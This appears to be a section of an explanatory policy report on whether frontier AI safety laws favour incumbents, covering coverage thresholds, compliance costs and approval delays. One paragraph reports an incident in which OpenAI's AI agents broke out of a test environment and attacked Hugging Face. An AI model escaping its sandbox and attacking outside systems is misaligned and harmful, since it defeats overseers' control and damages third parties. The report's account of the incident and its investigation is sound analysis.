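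The regulator in the model learns how dangerous a drug is by watching trial results. A mistaken approval would permanently damage its reputation, so it has a reason to wait for more evidence. Patients who want the drug press it to hurry. It approves once another month of evidence is no longer worth the delay, which happens sooner if it was less uncertain to begin with. Its uncertainty, S, shrinks over time according to

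1/S = 1/s + t/σ²

where s is the uncertainty at the start, t is the length of the review and σ² measures how noisy the trial results are.

Suppose σ² is 4, with time in months, and the regulator wants to reduce its uncertainty to 0.5. An unknown company starts at s = 2, because the regulator is unsure about both the drug and the company's standards. A company whose standards it knows well from earlier applications starts at s = 1. The unknown company waits six months and the familiar one waits four, even if their drugs are equally safe and their trials go equally well. The regulator in Carpenter's model also considers the estimated danger, but familiarity shortens the review in the same way. A familiar company can get approval faster than an unknown one even if its safety record is somewhat worse than average.

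Companies that reach a market early also have an advantage because fewer patients press the regulator to approve later drugs. Suppose 10,000 people have a disease and the first drug cures 60% of them, or 6,000 people. An equally good second drug would cure 60% of the remaining 4,000, or 2,400 people. Carpenter assumed that patients who already have a treatment stop lobbying for another, even a better or cheaper one. Large companies benefit because they tend to enter new markets first and can survive a delay more easily than a startup that needs revenue from its only product.

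Carpenter proposed ways to distinguish this from capture. If familiarity is the cause, large companies' advantage should shrink or disappear when researchers compare companies that have submitted the same number of products. An early drug's advantage should also depend on how well patients, rather than producers, are organised. Earlier studies had found faster approvals for companies with more applications, which fits the model. But companies with more applications are usually larger, so those findings alone cannot rule out capture. Familiarity and capture can also reinforce each other, since a company with political influence gains more from being early.

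### Which companies pay the most

The drug studies divide companies into large and small, which can hide what happens to those in between. *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, by Trebbi and Zhang, uses data on the occupations in American workplaces to estimate how much of each firm's wage bill pays for compliance work. The share is lowest for the smallest firms, peaks at around 500 employees and then falls. An earlier version by Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) put the average at between 1.34% and 3.33% of the wage bill, or $239 billion in 2014.

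Firms with about 500 employees spend a 47% larger share of their wage bill on complying with regulation than the smallest firms do, and an 18% larger share than large firms do, according to The Regulatory Review's *Estimating the Impact of Regulation on Business*. On this measure, large firms spend a share about 25% larger than the smallest firms do, contrary to what critics of AI regulation usually assume.

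The researchers suggest fixed costs, exemptions for small firms and uneven enforcement as the reasons. Exemptions and light enforcement can explain why the smallest firms pay little. As a firm grows, it loses these advantages before it is large enough to spread the fixed costs over many employees. Some firms respond by staying small. In France, where many labour rules begin at 50 employees, an unusually large number of firms stop just below that size.

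The measure leaves out outside lawyers and consultants, on whom small companies may rely more. A Cato Institute brief of the same title cites surveys in which outside advisers accounted for only 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. A bigger problem for the argument about entry is that the data include only existing firms, so they miss founders who looked at the rules and gave up.

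### Philip Morris and the tobacco law

Philip Morris USA, the maker of Marlboro, is the best-known recent case of an incumbent openly supporting regulation. It sold about half of all American cigarettes when Congress passed the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act in 2009, and it had called for FDA regulation for years. Health groups such as the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids also supported the bill, as Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists would predict. Philip Morris's main rivals, Reynolds American and Lorillard, opposed the bill, which critics nicknamed the "Marlboro Monopoly Act".

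They had good reason to be suspicious. A tobacco product that was not on sale by 15 February 2007 now needed FDA authorisation, unless the agency found it substantially equivalent to an older one. The law also restricted advertising, which challengers need more than well-known brands do. Johnson and colleagues cite three earlier studies in which limits on cigarette advertising led to higher market concentration.

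Ten years after the law passed, Philip Morris still had about half of the cigarette market. Lorillard gained share in the first few years, even though it had opposed the law. Its main brand was Newport, a menthol cigarette, and the law banned other flavours but not menthol. The number of large companies fell in 2015 through a merger, when Reynolds bought Lorillard. The monopoly that the law's opponents predicted did not happen, but Philip Morris may still have benefited from the law, because its share might have fallen without it.

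The serious challenge came from Juul, an e-cigarette that went on sale in 2015, when the FDA did not yet regulate e-cigarettes under the law. The FDA extended its tobacco rules to e-cigarettes in 2016 but let existing products stay on the market while their makers sought authorisation. By 2018 Juul dominated American e-cigarette sales. That year Altria, the parent company of Philip Morris USA, paid $12.8 billion for a 35% stake in Juul, and it later lost nearly all of that money.

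The share of American adults who smoked fell from about 21% in 2009 to 14% in 2019. Smoking had already been declining for decades, so the law accounts for at most part of the drop. But if it reduced smoking at all, it did some good, whatever Philip Morris's motives were.

### Approval that helps newcomers

Regulation can also help a newcomer by giving buyers a reason to trust its product. Patients cannot tell whether a cheap, unfamiliar pill contains the right drug in the right dose, so without some guarantee many would pay extra for a brand they know. Until 1984, makers of generic copies of newer American drugs often had to repeat expensive trials. A law passed that year let them show instead that the copy delivers the same ingredient to the body in the same way. Pharmacists can use the FDA's published list of equivalent drugs to replace a brand with a generic. Generics filled 19% of American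 prescriptions in 1984 and fill about 90% today.

Miller compared Amodei's proposals to an approval process that no generic drug maker could afford. The history of generics shows that the cost of approval depends on what the regulator requires newcomers to prove. Generics succeeded partly because of the 1984 law, and partly because patents expired and state laws made substitution easier. FDA approval also gave pharmacists and patients a reason to trust companies they had never heard of.

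In 2017, Congress renewed the fees that fund FDA review of generic drugs and lowered barriers to making them. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan reports that significantly more companies then entered the market and that consumer prices fell. Easier competition from generics discourages companies from inventing new drugs, but Mulligan estimates that consumers gained more from lower prices than they lost from reduced innovation.

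### What carries over to frontier AI

A frontier developer needs billions of dollars of computing to enter the market, so the direct cost of paperwork and testing probably matters much less than it did for apps. If a newcomer needs $5 billion and a safety law adds $20 million, the law raises its entry cost by 0.4%, which would stop only a company that was barely willing to enter. To match the effect that Grabowski and Vernon estimated for drugs, the law would have to add $5 billion. A small developer that adapts existing models is more like an app developer. If the same law applied to it, $20 million would almost certainly put it out of business.

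Delay could cost a frontier newcomer far more than testing. If investors expect a return of 10% a year on that $5 billion, a three-month wait costs about $125 million, not counting the value the model loses as it becomes outdated. Incumbents would lose money from delay too, but they could keep selling their earlier models. A drug company can count on years of patent protection after approval, whereas an AI developer may have only months before competitors catch up.

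Carpenter's argument applies wherever an agency must approve a model before release. An agency that has already tested ten of Anthropic's models will know how the company works, and may need longer to judge a newcomer's first. Customers who are satisfied with the models they have will put little pressure on the agency to hurry. Newcomers could face slower approvals even if the agency were fair and no incumbent had lobbied for the law, so the delay would not by itself be evidence of capture.

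If a law makes businesses responsible for the AI models they use, banks and hospitals may choose a famous supplier because it seems legally safer, as websites chose Google in the web study. This risk has little to do with the cost of compliance. Official test results could instead help an unknown developer, as they helped generics, if they gave cautious buyers good reason to trust it.

How much the public loses when a newcomer stays out depends partly on how many companies already compete. In the simple market used earlier to explain the theory, keeping out a second company leaves the price at 55 instead of 40, while keeping out a sixth leaves it at 25 instead of about 22.9. That calculation covers only prices, and only where every company sells the same product. The app study suggests that the larger loss may be in innovation, because nobody could tell in advance which of the missing apps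 would have succeeded. For the same reason, Miller could be right that small developers will make the next breakthroughs, but a law would prevent those breakthroughs only if it covered those developers.

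## Which developers do AI safety laws and bills cover?

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI safety laws that apply only to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. That is ten times the threshold in the draft bill that Sacks said would cover most of Silicon Valley. Most of the duties apply only if the developer also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. The ten-person startup in Miller's column would have no duties under these laws unless it trained its own frontier model. The European Union's AI Act has a lower compute threshold and no revenue threshold, so a small company can have the same duties as Google.

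### What the laws require

California's SB 53 came first, in September 2025. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model above the compute threshold. A "large frontier developer" has also exceeded the revenue threshold, counting its affiliates' revenue. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use nearly identical definitions.

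| Law | Compute threshold | Revenue threshold | Lighter duties | Heavier duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million | All frontier developers: short report on each new model, incident reports within 15 days, no misleading statements about catastrophic risk, whistleblower protection | Large developers: publish and follow a safety framework, summarise risk assessments, report risks from internal use, give staff an anonymous channel | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
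| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours and no whistleblower rules | As in California without the staff channel, plus registration and a share of the regulator's costs | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only |
| Illinois, SB 315 (main duties phased in during 2027 and 2028) | 10^26 FLOP | $500 million | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours | As in California, plus registration, fees and a yearly outside audit | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation, large developers only |
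| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (fines possible since August 2026) | 10^25 FLOP for "systemic risk" | None | Below the threshold: technical documentation, information for businesses that build on the model, copyright policy, summary of training data | Above it, in addition: test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, secure the model | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

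The state laws cover catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human supervision, or a model that escapes its developer's control. The laws do not cover bias, copyright or job losses.

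SB 53 requires a large developer to have a safety framework that describes how it tests for dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model and protects the model from theft. The developer must then follow the framework. SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of safety for models. Developers only have to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. A company can therefore lower its legal risk by promising less.

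The California legislature noted that the major developers were already publishing such frameworks voluntarily, so SB 53 required them to do much of what they already did. A law like that can raise a rival's costs more than an incumbent's, as in the earlier example of the voluntary safety check. But SB 53 requires a framework only from developers with more than $500 million in revenue, so the rival most likely to be disadvantaged is another large company that had done less safety work.

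Illinois went further than the other two states by requiring an independent audit every year from 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor checks whether a large developer has complied with the law and followed its own framework, but cannot stop a model's release. The auditor and developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. The developer must publish the report, with redactions for trade secrets and security.

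New York and Illinois also bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state until they file a disclosure statement and pay their share of the regulator's costs. The statement mostly lists names, addresses, major owners and contacts. Neither state requires an official to approve the model, as a licensing system would. New York's regulator may add reporting requirements without a new law.

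### Frontier developers with less revenue

A developer that crosses the compute threshold but not the revenue threshold still has duties. In California, its report on each new model must give the model's release date, supported languages, output types, intended uses and any restrictions, along with the developer's website and a way to contact the developer. Most companies would put these facts on a product page anyway. The developer must also report critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone, and it may not mislead the public about catastrophic risk.

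The penalty clauses in all three states cover only large developers. A smaller developer that failed to publish its report would be breaking the law, but the attorney general could not fine it under those clauses. SB 53's whistleblower rules are easier to enforce against small frontier developers, because a safety employee who is punished for reporting a serious danger can sue, ask a court to stop the retaliation and recover legal fees.

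A startup that spends a few thousand dollars fine-tuning an open-weight model is probably exempt in California and New York, even if another company trained that model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. The adjusted model is above the threshold, because the computing used for its original training is counted together with any later fine-tuning. But both states define a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" that much computing, and the startup hasn't. Illinois's definition is shorter and leaves slightly more room to argue that the startup is covered.

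The EU gives small companies less protection. It presumes that any developer's model poses a systemic risk if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP, although the developer can try to persuade the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, for instance because many businesses use it. Open-weight developers don't have to do some of the paperwork unless their model poses a systemic risk. Under guidelines the Commission issued in 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a developer's duties only if it uses more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

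The EU's maximum fine can also be a larger share of turnover for small companies. The maximum is €15 million or 3% of turnover, whichever is higher, so the €15 million figure applies to any company with turnover below €500 million. A company with €20 million in turnover could in theory be fined three-quarters of it, while one with €200 billion could be fined at most 3%, or €6 billion. The Commission has to keep fines proportionate, so the small company is unlikely to face the maximum.

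### Which companies are above and below the thresholds

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are above both American thresholds. Elon Musk's xAI could not have avoided the revenue threshold by keeping its own sales low, because the revenue of companies under common control is counted together. Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese company Alibaba have revenue far above $500 million, so each has every duty of a large developer once it trains a model with more than 10^26 FLOP. A cloud company that only resells another developer's model, such as Claude or ChatGPT, is not a frontier developer.

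Some well-known challengers have trained capable models well below the American threshold. A standard estimate of training compute multiplies the number of parameters the model uses for each token (a word or part of a word) by the number of training tokens, and then by six. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024:

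6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a thirtieth of the American threshold and a third of the European one. DeepSeek built R1 on V3, and in January 2025 R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding. The same formula gives about 3 × 10^24 for Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot AI released that July. Both companies may have crossed a threshold with later models, but V3 and Kimi K2 show that a serious competitor could avoid being covered by any American frontier law.

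The EU's rules cover the French developer Mistral, one of Europe's few challengers to the American labs, but American state laws may not. The research group Epoch AI estimated that Mistral Large 2, released in 2024, was trained with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is twice the European threshold and a fifth of the American one. For that model, Mistral would have the EU's heavier duties and none in California.

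A well-funded laboratory with no product could exceed the compute threshold and still have only the lighter duties. It could train a model as dangerous as any incumbent's without having to publish a safety framework. The article *Congress moves at tech pace* calls this gap the "Ilya loophole", after the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Safe Superintelligence, which he co-founded, had raised about $3 billion by 2025 without releasing a product.

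The revenue threshold also applies with a delay, because it is based on revenue from the previous calendar year. A developer that earned $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would not become a large developer until January 2028. This gives a fast-growing challenger time to prepare, but the heavier duties then all take effect at once, however far its revenue exceeds the threshold.

### Earlier versions with stricter thresholds

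California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025). The bill would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of more than $100 million, and some versions fine-tuned at a cost of more than $10 million. It had no revenue threshold. Developers would have needed yearly outside audits and a way to shut a model down, and they could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. If a violation caused serious harm, the penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, or 30% for a later violation.

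Under SB 1047, a startup that had raised $200 million and spent most of it on one training run would have had the same duties as Google. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller specialised ones might be just as dangerous. A law that met his objection would cover more small developers, which would make the problem for challengers worse.

New York's law became easier on challengers before it took effect. The first version defined large developers by their use of computing, but an amendment replaced this with California's $500 million revenue threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The amendment also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for each later one. Rich startups with little revenue gained from the new threshold, but the lower penalties helped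 only large developers. The final law also dropped the outside audits and whistleblower protection in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

### The bills in Congress

In July 2026, a bipartisan group led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which sorts developers into three tiers. The lowest covers any developer above 10^26 FLOP. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) classes a developer as "large" if it also had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years. The "very large" tier starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. *Congress moves at tech pace* estimated that this tier contained roughly five companies.

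The bill would require every frontier developer to publish a report on each new model and disclose safety incidents. Large developers would also need a safety framework, a yearly audit and registration. Very large ones would have to hire a government-licensed organisation to continuously assess whether they have reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. *Congress moves at tech pace* praised the bill for closing the "Ilya loophole" in an earlier draft, which let a lab without revenue train frontier models with no duties. The July version closes it only partly. A lab that had spent $5 billion but earned nothing would still be in the lowest tier, because the higher tiers require both spending and revenue.

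The July bill was in some ways harder on small frontier developers than SB 53. They would have to report a model's capabilities and risk assessments as well as the basic facts. The penalty for breaking the reporting rules was up to $1 million per violation per day, and Trahan's summary does not limit it to large developers. The Secretary of Commerce could also temporarily suspend any developer's frontier model if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

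Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by early December. Congress was then considering it and two other bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The July version would have overridden much of the three state laws, but none of the December bills would override stronger state rules.

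The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of these proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a true licensing system, requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. It would also require developers to meet government safety standards and pay for harm their models unintentionally caused to third parties, and it would let the government limit how fast their models' capabilities grew.

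The choice of threshold matters much more in these bills than in the state laws. If a state law's compute threshold covers a startup, the startup has to publish a short report. Under MONITOR, the same startup could not release its model without permission. It might also wait longer for permission than an incumbent would, since in Carpenter's model of drug approval even an unbiased regulator takes longer to judge an unfamiliar company.

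### How fixed thresholds drift

A compute threshold that stays at 10^26 FLOP will cover more developers as computing gets cheaper. An Nvidia H100, a chip widely used for training, performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, so a training run of 10^26 operations takes around 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, that costs about $140 million. If the price of computing halved every two years, the same run would cost $70 million after two years and $35 million after four. Many startups that can't afford a run that large today could then afford one.

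In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning forecast that by the end of 2028, between 45 and 148 models will have been trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and between 103 and 306 with more than 10^25. They also expected the number of new models above each threshold to grow every year. If a law instead covered only models within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, their median forecast was a steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

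These forecasts count models, and one lab can release several in a year, so the number of companies covered will grow more slowly than the number of models. Under the state laws, a newly covered company has only the lighter duties until its revenue passes $500 million. Sacks's prediction is therefore more plausible for a law with a low compute threshold and no revenue threshold.

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less computing. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, though the true figure could be anywhere from five to 14 months. At that rate, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP would need about 1.2 × 10^25 after two years and about 4 × 10^24, below even the EU's threshold, after three.

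A fixed computing threshold can miss dangerous models while covering weaker ones. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP to produce today, in three years a company could produce it with less computing and fall below the threshold, while another company that trained inefficiently above the threshold would have to report on a weaker model. The first version of SB 1047 tried to avoid this by also covering models that performed as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP. But a developer may not know how well a model performs until training ends, whereas it can calculate the computing in advance.

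The first version of the RAISE Act also covered some models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The final version has no such rule, so a distilled model could have many of a frontier model's abilities and still be below the threshold.

The California legislature anticipated some of these problems, and acknowledged in SB 53 that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require new legislation. The state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and consider whether developers can tell in advance if the law covers them. But the department can only recommend changes, so the threshold stays the same until legislators act. The July version of the FRONTIER Act let officials raise the thresholds themselves. They could use that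 power to limit the growing number of covered models, but not to cover dangerous models that fall below the threshold.

### Are smaller companies completely exempt?

In August 2026, Amodei answered the charge of regulatory capture by writing that SB 53 and SB 1047 "completely exempt" any company below a certain amount of revenue or training cost. He gave the SB 53 threshold as $500 million and said that Anthropic had objected to the lower threshold in SB 1047.

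Amodei was wrong about SB 53. A company with $100 million in revenue that trains a model above 10^26 FLOP has to publish reports, disclose incidents and protect whistleblowers. Only companies that stay below that compute threshold are completely exempt, whatever their revenue. He was closer to the truth about SB 1047, which exempted models that cost less to train than its thresholds, but a company that trained a model above them would have had all the bill's duties, however little it earned.

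The mistake makes no difference to the vast majority of startups, which will never train a frontier model. It matters for the few challengers that can afford to, which are the ones most likely to take customers from Anthropic. Even so, SB 53 imposes only light duties on them and heavier ones on Anthropic. Amodei is correct in his broader claim that the law burdens frontier companies more than smaller competitors. The New York and Illinois laws do the same, since they require only large developers to register, pay fees and, in Illinois, undergo audits.

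Anthropic's own 2026 proposals support him less well. In June, Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for mandatory outside testing of every model above a compute threshold and for government power to block unsafe ones. Its list of requirements did not exempt companies with little revenue. In August, he defended stricter tests for frontier models, which would help challengers that are still catching up but not a startup whose first model reached the frontier.

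The draft bill that leaked in October was weaker in other ways. Hashim (2026) explained in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators could certify themselves and that the government would have had to persuade a court before blocking a model. Those terms would have made the law easier on every developer it covered, including Anthropic. But if this was the draft that Sacks attacked, its compute threshold was 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in the state laws that Amodei had cited two months earlier. A model the size of Mistral Large 2 would have been above that threshold.

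## How much does compliance cost, and who can bear it?

The paperwork and outside testing that current AI safety laws require probably cost a large frontier developer between a few hundred thousand and a few million dollars a year. A company that spends $1 billion on training a model would hardly notice. If the same duties applied to a startup that spends $5 million on training, they could add almost 50% to that amount. Waiting two or three months for official approval could cost either company far more than the testing.

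Governments have published few estimates of what developers pay to comply. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025), the fiscal analysis of California's bill, estimates the state's costs but not developers'. The Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year to handle incident reports and enforce the law.

### Frameworks and reports

A company needs only one safety framework no matter how many models or customers it has, so the cost of writing it is fixed. Reports on new models add a cost for each release, but neither cost grows with sales.

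In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked leading chatbots to read the RAISE Act and estimate how many hours a frontier company would need to comply. Rinehart, who criticised the bill in the piece, writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. The chatbots estimated 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year, or roughly one full-time employee, and 280 to 1,600 hours for each later year. These estimates are for an earlier version of the bill that required outside audits, which the final law does not.

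Rinehart had used this method before, in *How much might AI legislation cost in the U.S.?*, and called its estimates "heroic". That post used hourly rates of $100.61 for an in-house lawyer and $395 for an outside software engineer. At those rates, complying with the RAISE Act would cost between about $108,000 and $1.1 million in the first year. The estimate is weak evidence because it relies on a chatbot's guess, but Rinehart, as a critic of the bill, had little reason to choose a method that made compliance look cheap.

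The US Commerce Department estimated the work involved in a similar duty in the Federal Register (2024). It proposed quarterly reports from anyone who trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP or owned a very large computing cluster. The department expected the reports to take 5,000 hours a year in total, and thought that at most 15 companies were above the thresholds, all of them "well-resourced". That is about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 each for five. The rule never took effect, because President Trump revoked the order it was based on in January 2025.

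Three trade groups, including the US Chamber of Commerce, objected that 5,000 hours was far too low. An executive at a cryptocurrency payments company guessed that each developer would spend between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Official paperwork estimates can be badly wrong in either direction. Rinehart recounts that government auditors once found that an agency had underestimated the cost of one form by as much as $270 million, while the estimate for another was more than 12 million hours too high.

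Part of the cost of incident reporting is fixed, because somebody has to be on call. Under the EU's code of practice for developers, a company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a cybersecurity breach and ten for a death, according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. The rest depends on the number of incidents, which probably rises with the number of models and users.

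Investigating an incident can cost much more than reporting it. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's computing credits in a six-day investigation, according to TNW's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). METR used an OpenAI model to read the records of about 1,200 agents and more than 70,000 messages. OpenAI provided the credits for free. A challenger without a model good enough for this work would have to pay an incumbent the market price to use one. However, the state laws require only a report, not an investigation on this scale.

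Continuous monitoring would cost even more. TNW reports that OpenAI uses 20% of its computing power to watch its own systems. If a law required that, the cost would grow with use, so a small developer might spend about the same share of its computing power as a large one. The rule wouldn't favour large companies the way a fixed cost does.

### Outside testing

The cost of third-party evaluation depends on what the law requires the evaluator to examine. Illinois requires one audit per company per year, so the cost is close to fixed. If a law required a separate evaluation of each model, a company that released six models a year would pay for six evaluations.

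The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) estimated costs per model for an early draft of the European law. The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted stricter rules, used public data, interviews with experts and prices from other regulated industries. It assumed that a developer would need five extra staff for three months to test a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, and a third more time for each tenfold increase in computing. These were its results, in millions of euros:

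| Training compute | Total investment | Internal tests | External tests | Documents and quality management | Compliance as share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 60.7 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.36 | 1.34% |
| 10^25 FLOP | 234.5 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.42% |
| 10^26 FLOP | 1,992.5 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.07% |

In The Future Society's table, the largest model costs 33 times as much to build as the smallest, but less than twice as much to bring into compliance. The Future Society called all these compliance costs negligible, but its table supports the critics' point about scale. As a share of the cost of building the model, compliance costs the smallest developer 19 times as much as the largest.

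The shares are low partly because the investment includes the full price of the chips, which a company can reuse for other models. At the rental price used earlier to estimate training costs, 10^26 FLOP would cost about $140 million, and the same compliance work would cost about 1% of that.

More recent figures for outside testing are higher. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) estimates prices for four levels of audit, "with very high uncertainty". At the lowest level, which costs $300,000 to $600,000, a small team tests a model for a few weeks and takes the company's statements largely at face value. At the next level, which costs $1 million or more, auditors spend months gathering their own evidence and check that the model they tested is the one the company deploys. The top two levels involve continuous access and could cost several million dollars a year, but the third is very difficult today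 and the fourth is not yet feasible.

Challengers may also have trouble finding an auditor. Few experts are qualified, and many who are hold shares in the companies that need auditing. According to the California State Assembly analysis, an early draft of SB 53 delayed its audit requirement to give the auditing industry time to grow. Legislators later dropped the requirement. If every large lab books the best auditors for years ahead, a newcomer may have to pay more or wait longer.

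### Protecting model weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights, its trained parameters, can run the model without paying to train it. The EU requires developers of models with systemic risk to secure the weights. The American state laws require large developers to explain how they secure theirs.

The Future Society did not price security separately, and no government has published a figure for it. As a rough guide, ten security specialists at €424,906 each, the highest salary in The Future Society's calculation, would cost €4.2 million a year, more than the paperwork and a $1 million audit combined. Much of this cost is fixed, since even a company with one model needs a capable security team. But it rises somewhat with sales, because a company with more customers may have to store the model's weights in more data centres.

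A company that has spent $140 million on a model has good reason to protect it anyway, so most of this spending is not a cost of regulation. The law adds only the cost of any security it requires beyond what the developer would choose. That cost could be large if a law demanded protection against foreign intelligence agencies, which few startups could provide.

### Three developers compared

A developer subject to every duty in the state laws would spend $2.1 million a year, excluding extra security, if it paid $1.1 million for paperwork (the top of the range from Rinehart's figures) and $1 million for an audit. A developer subject only to the lighter duties might need the 333 hours in the federal estimate, which would cost about $130,000 at $395 an hour.

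The incumbent in this comparison has Anthropic's annualized revenue, which was $65 billion by August 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Kahn's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (2026). The incumbent's training run costs $1 billion, a level that Epoch AI's *Rising costs training frontier AI models* projected the largest runs would pass by 2027. The challenger's training run has just crossed 10^26 FLOP, at a cost of $140 million. The startup has trained a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 for $4.6 million, at the same computing price. The challenger's and startup's revenues are assumptions.

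| | Frontier incumbent | Funded challenger | Startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | $1 billion | $140 million | $4.6 million |
| Yearly revenue | $65 billion | $100 million | $20 million |
| **Cost under the state laws** | $2.1 million | $130,000 | None |
| Share of training cost | 0.21% | 0.09% | 0% |
| Share of revenue | 0.003% | 0.13% | 0% |
| **Cost if every duty applied to everyone** | $2.1 million | $2.1 million | $2.1 million |
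| Share of training cost | 0.21% | 1.5% | 46% |
| Share of revenue | 0.003% | 2.1% | 10.5% |

Under the state laws, the challenger pays about 40 times as large a share of its revenue as the incumbent does, even though the challenger's duties are much lighter. But $130,000 would not stop a company that can raise $140 million to train a model, and even the full $2.1 million probably wouldn't. The full set of duties would be harder for the startup to bear, because it would take a tenth of the startup's revenue.

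Sacks is therefore right that large labs can absorb a fixed cost more easily, but the effect on challengers depends mainly on which companies the law covers. On 30 November he objected to a proposed threshold of 10^25 FLOP, saying it was about a hundredth of the computing used for leading models, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). A run of that size would cost about $14 million, and the full duties would add 15% to that. 24/7 Wall St. reported that Sacks had written in October that some ideas in the leaked draft bill could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies.

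If the true cost were ten times higher, the incumbent would still spend only 0.03% of its revenue, but the challenger would spend 21%, which could well decide whether it stayed in business. Exemptions are therefore much more important when compliance is expensive.

### What a delay costs

Suppose the incumbent has a new model that would increase its revenue by 10%, or $6.5 billion a year. Waiting 90 days to release it would postpone about $1.6 billion in sales, more than 700 times the cost of the paperwork and audit. The loss in profit would be smaller, because the company wouldn't have to pay for computing to serve those sales during the delay, and some customers would buy later anyway.

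If the challenger spends $10 million a month on staff and computing, a 90-day wait costs it $30 million before counting lost sales. That is far less than the incumbent's $1.6 billion, but it is 30% of the challenger's yearly revenue, compared with 2.5% of the incumbent's. The incumbent also has older models to sell.

Who loses more also depends on whether a rule delays only frontier models, which helps followers, or all models, which may help leaders. Suppose a leader finishes a model in January and a follower matches it in July. Without a delay, the leader has the best product for six months. If only the leader must wait three months, its advantage shrinks to three. If both must wait, the leader starts selling in April and the follower in October, so the leader keeps its six months and the follower has to survive three more months without the new product.

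The number of models that need approval would determine whether it creates the long queues that Sacks predicted. An agency that can examine 20 models a year could keep up with the 14 to 16 that Kumar and Manning forecast near the frontier. If a fixed threshold brought in 60 models a year, the backlog would grow by 40 each year, and after one year a new applicant would face a two-year wait. The existing state laws create no such queue because they don't require approval, but the MONITOR Act would require it.

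Some delay would happen even without a law. OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and some of its largest runs were still on hold in August. Anthropic later postponed training its next model by six weeks, according to VandeHei and Allen. If a company would have spent three months on safety testing anyway, a three-month review adds no delay if it runs alongside that testing, but adds the full three months if it starts only after the testing ends.

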